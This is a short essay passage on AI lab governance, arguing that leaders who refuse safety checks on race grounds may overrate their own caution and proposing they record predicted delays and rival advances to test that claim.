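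The objection also assumes that the company facing the checks is the careful one. Leaders who overrate their own caution would make the same argument, and would be wrong to think that slowing themselves down makes the world less safe. A lab's leaders could make the claim testable by writing down, before they refuse a check, how many weeks it would delay them, which rival would overtake them, and how likely that is. Within a year they would know whether their rivals had been as close as they feared.
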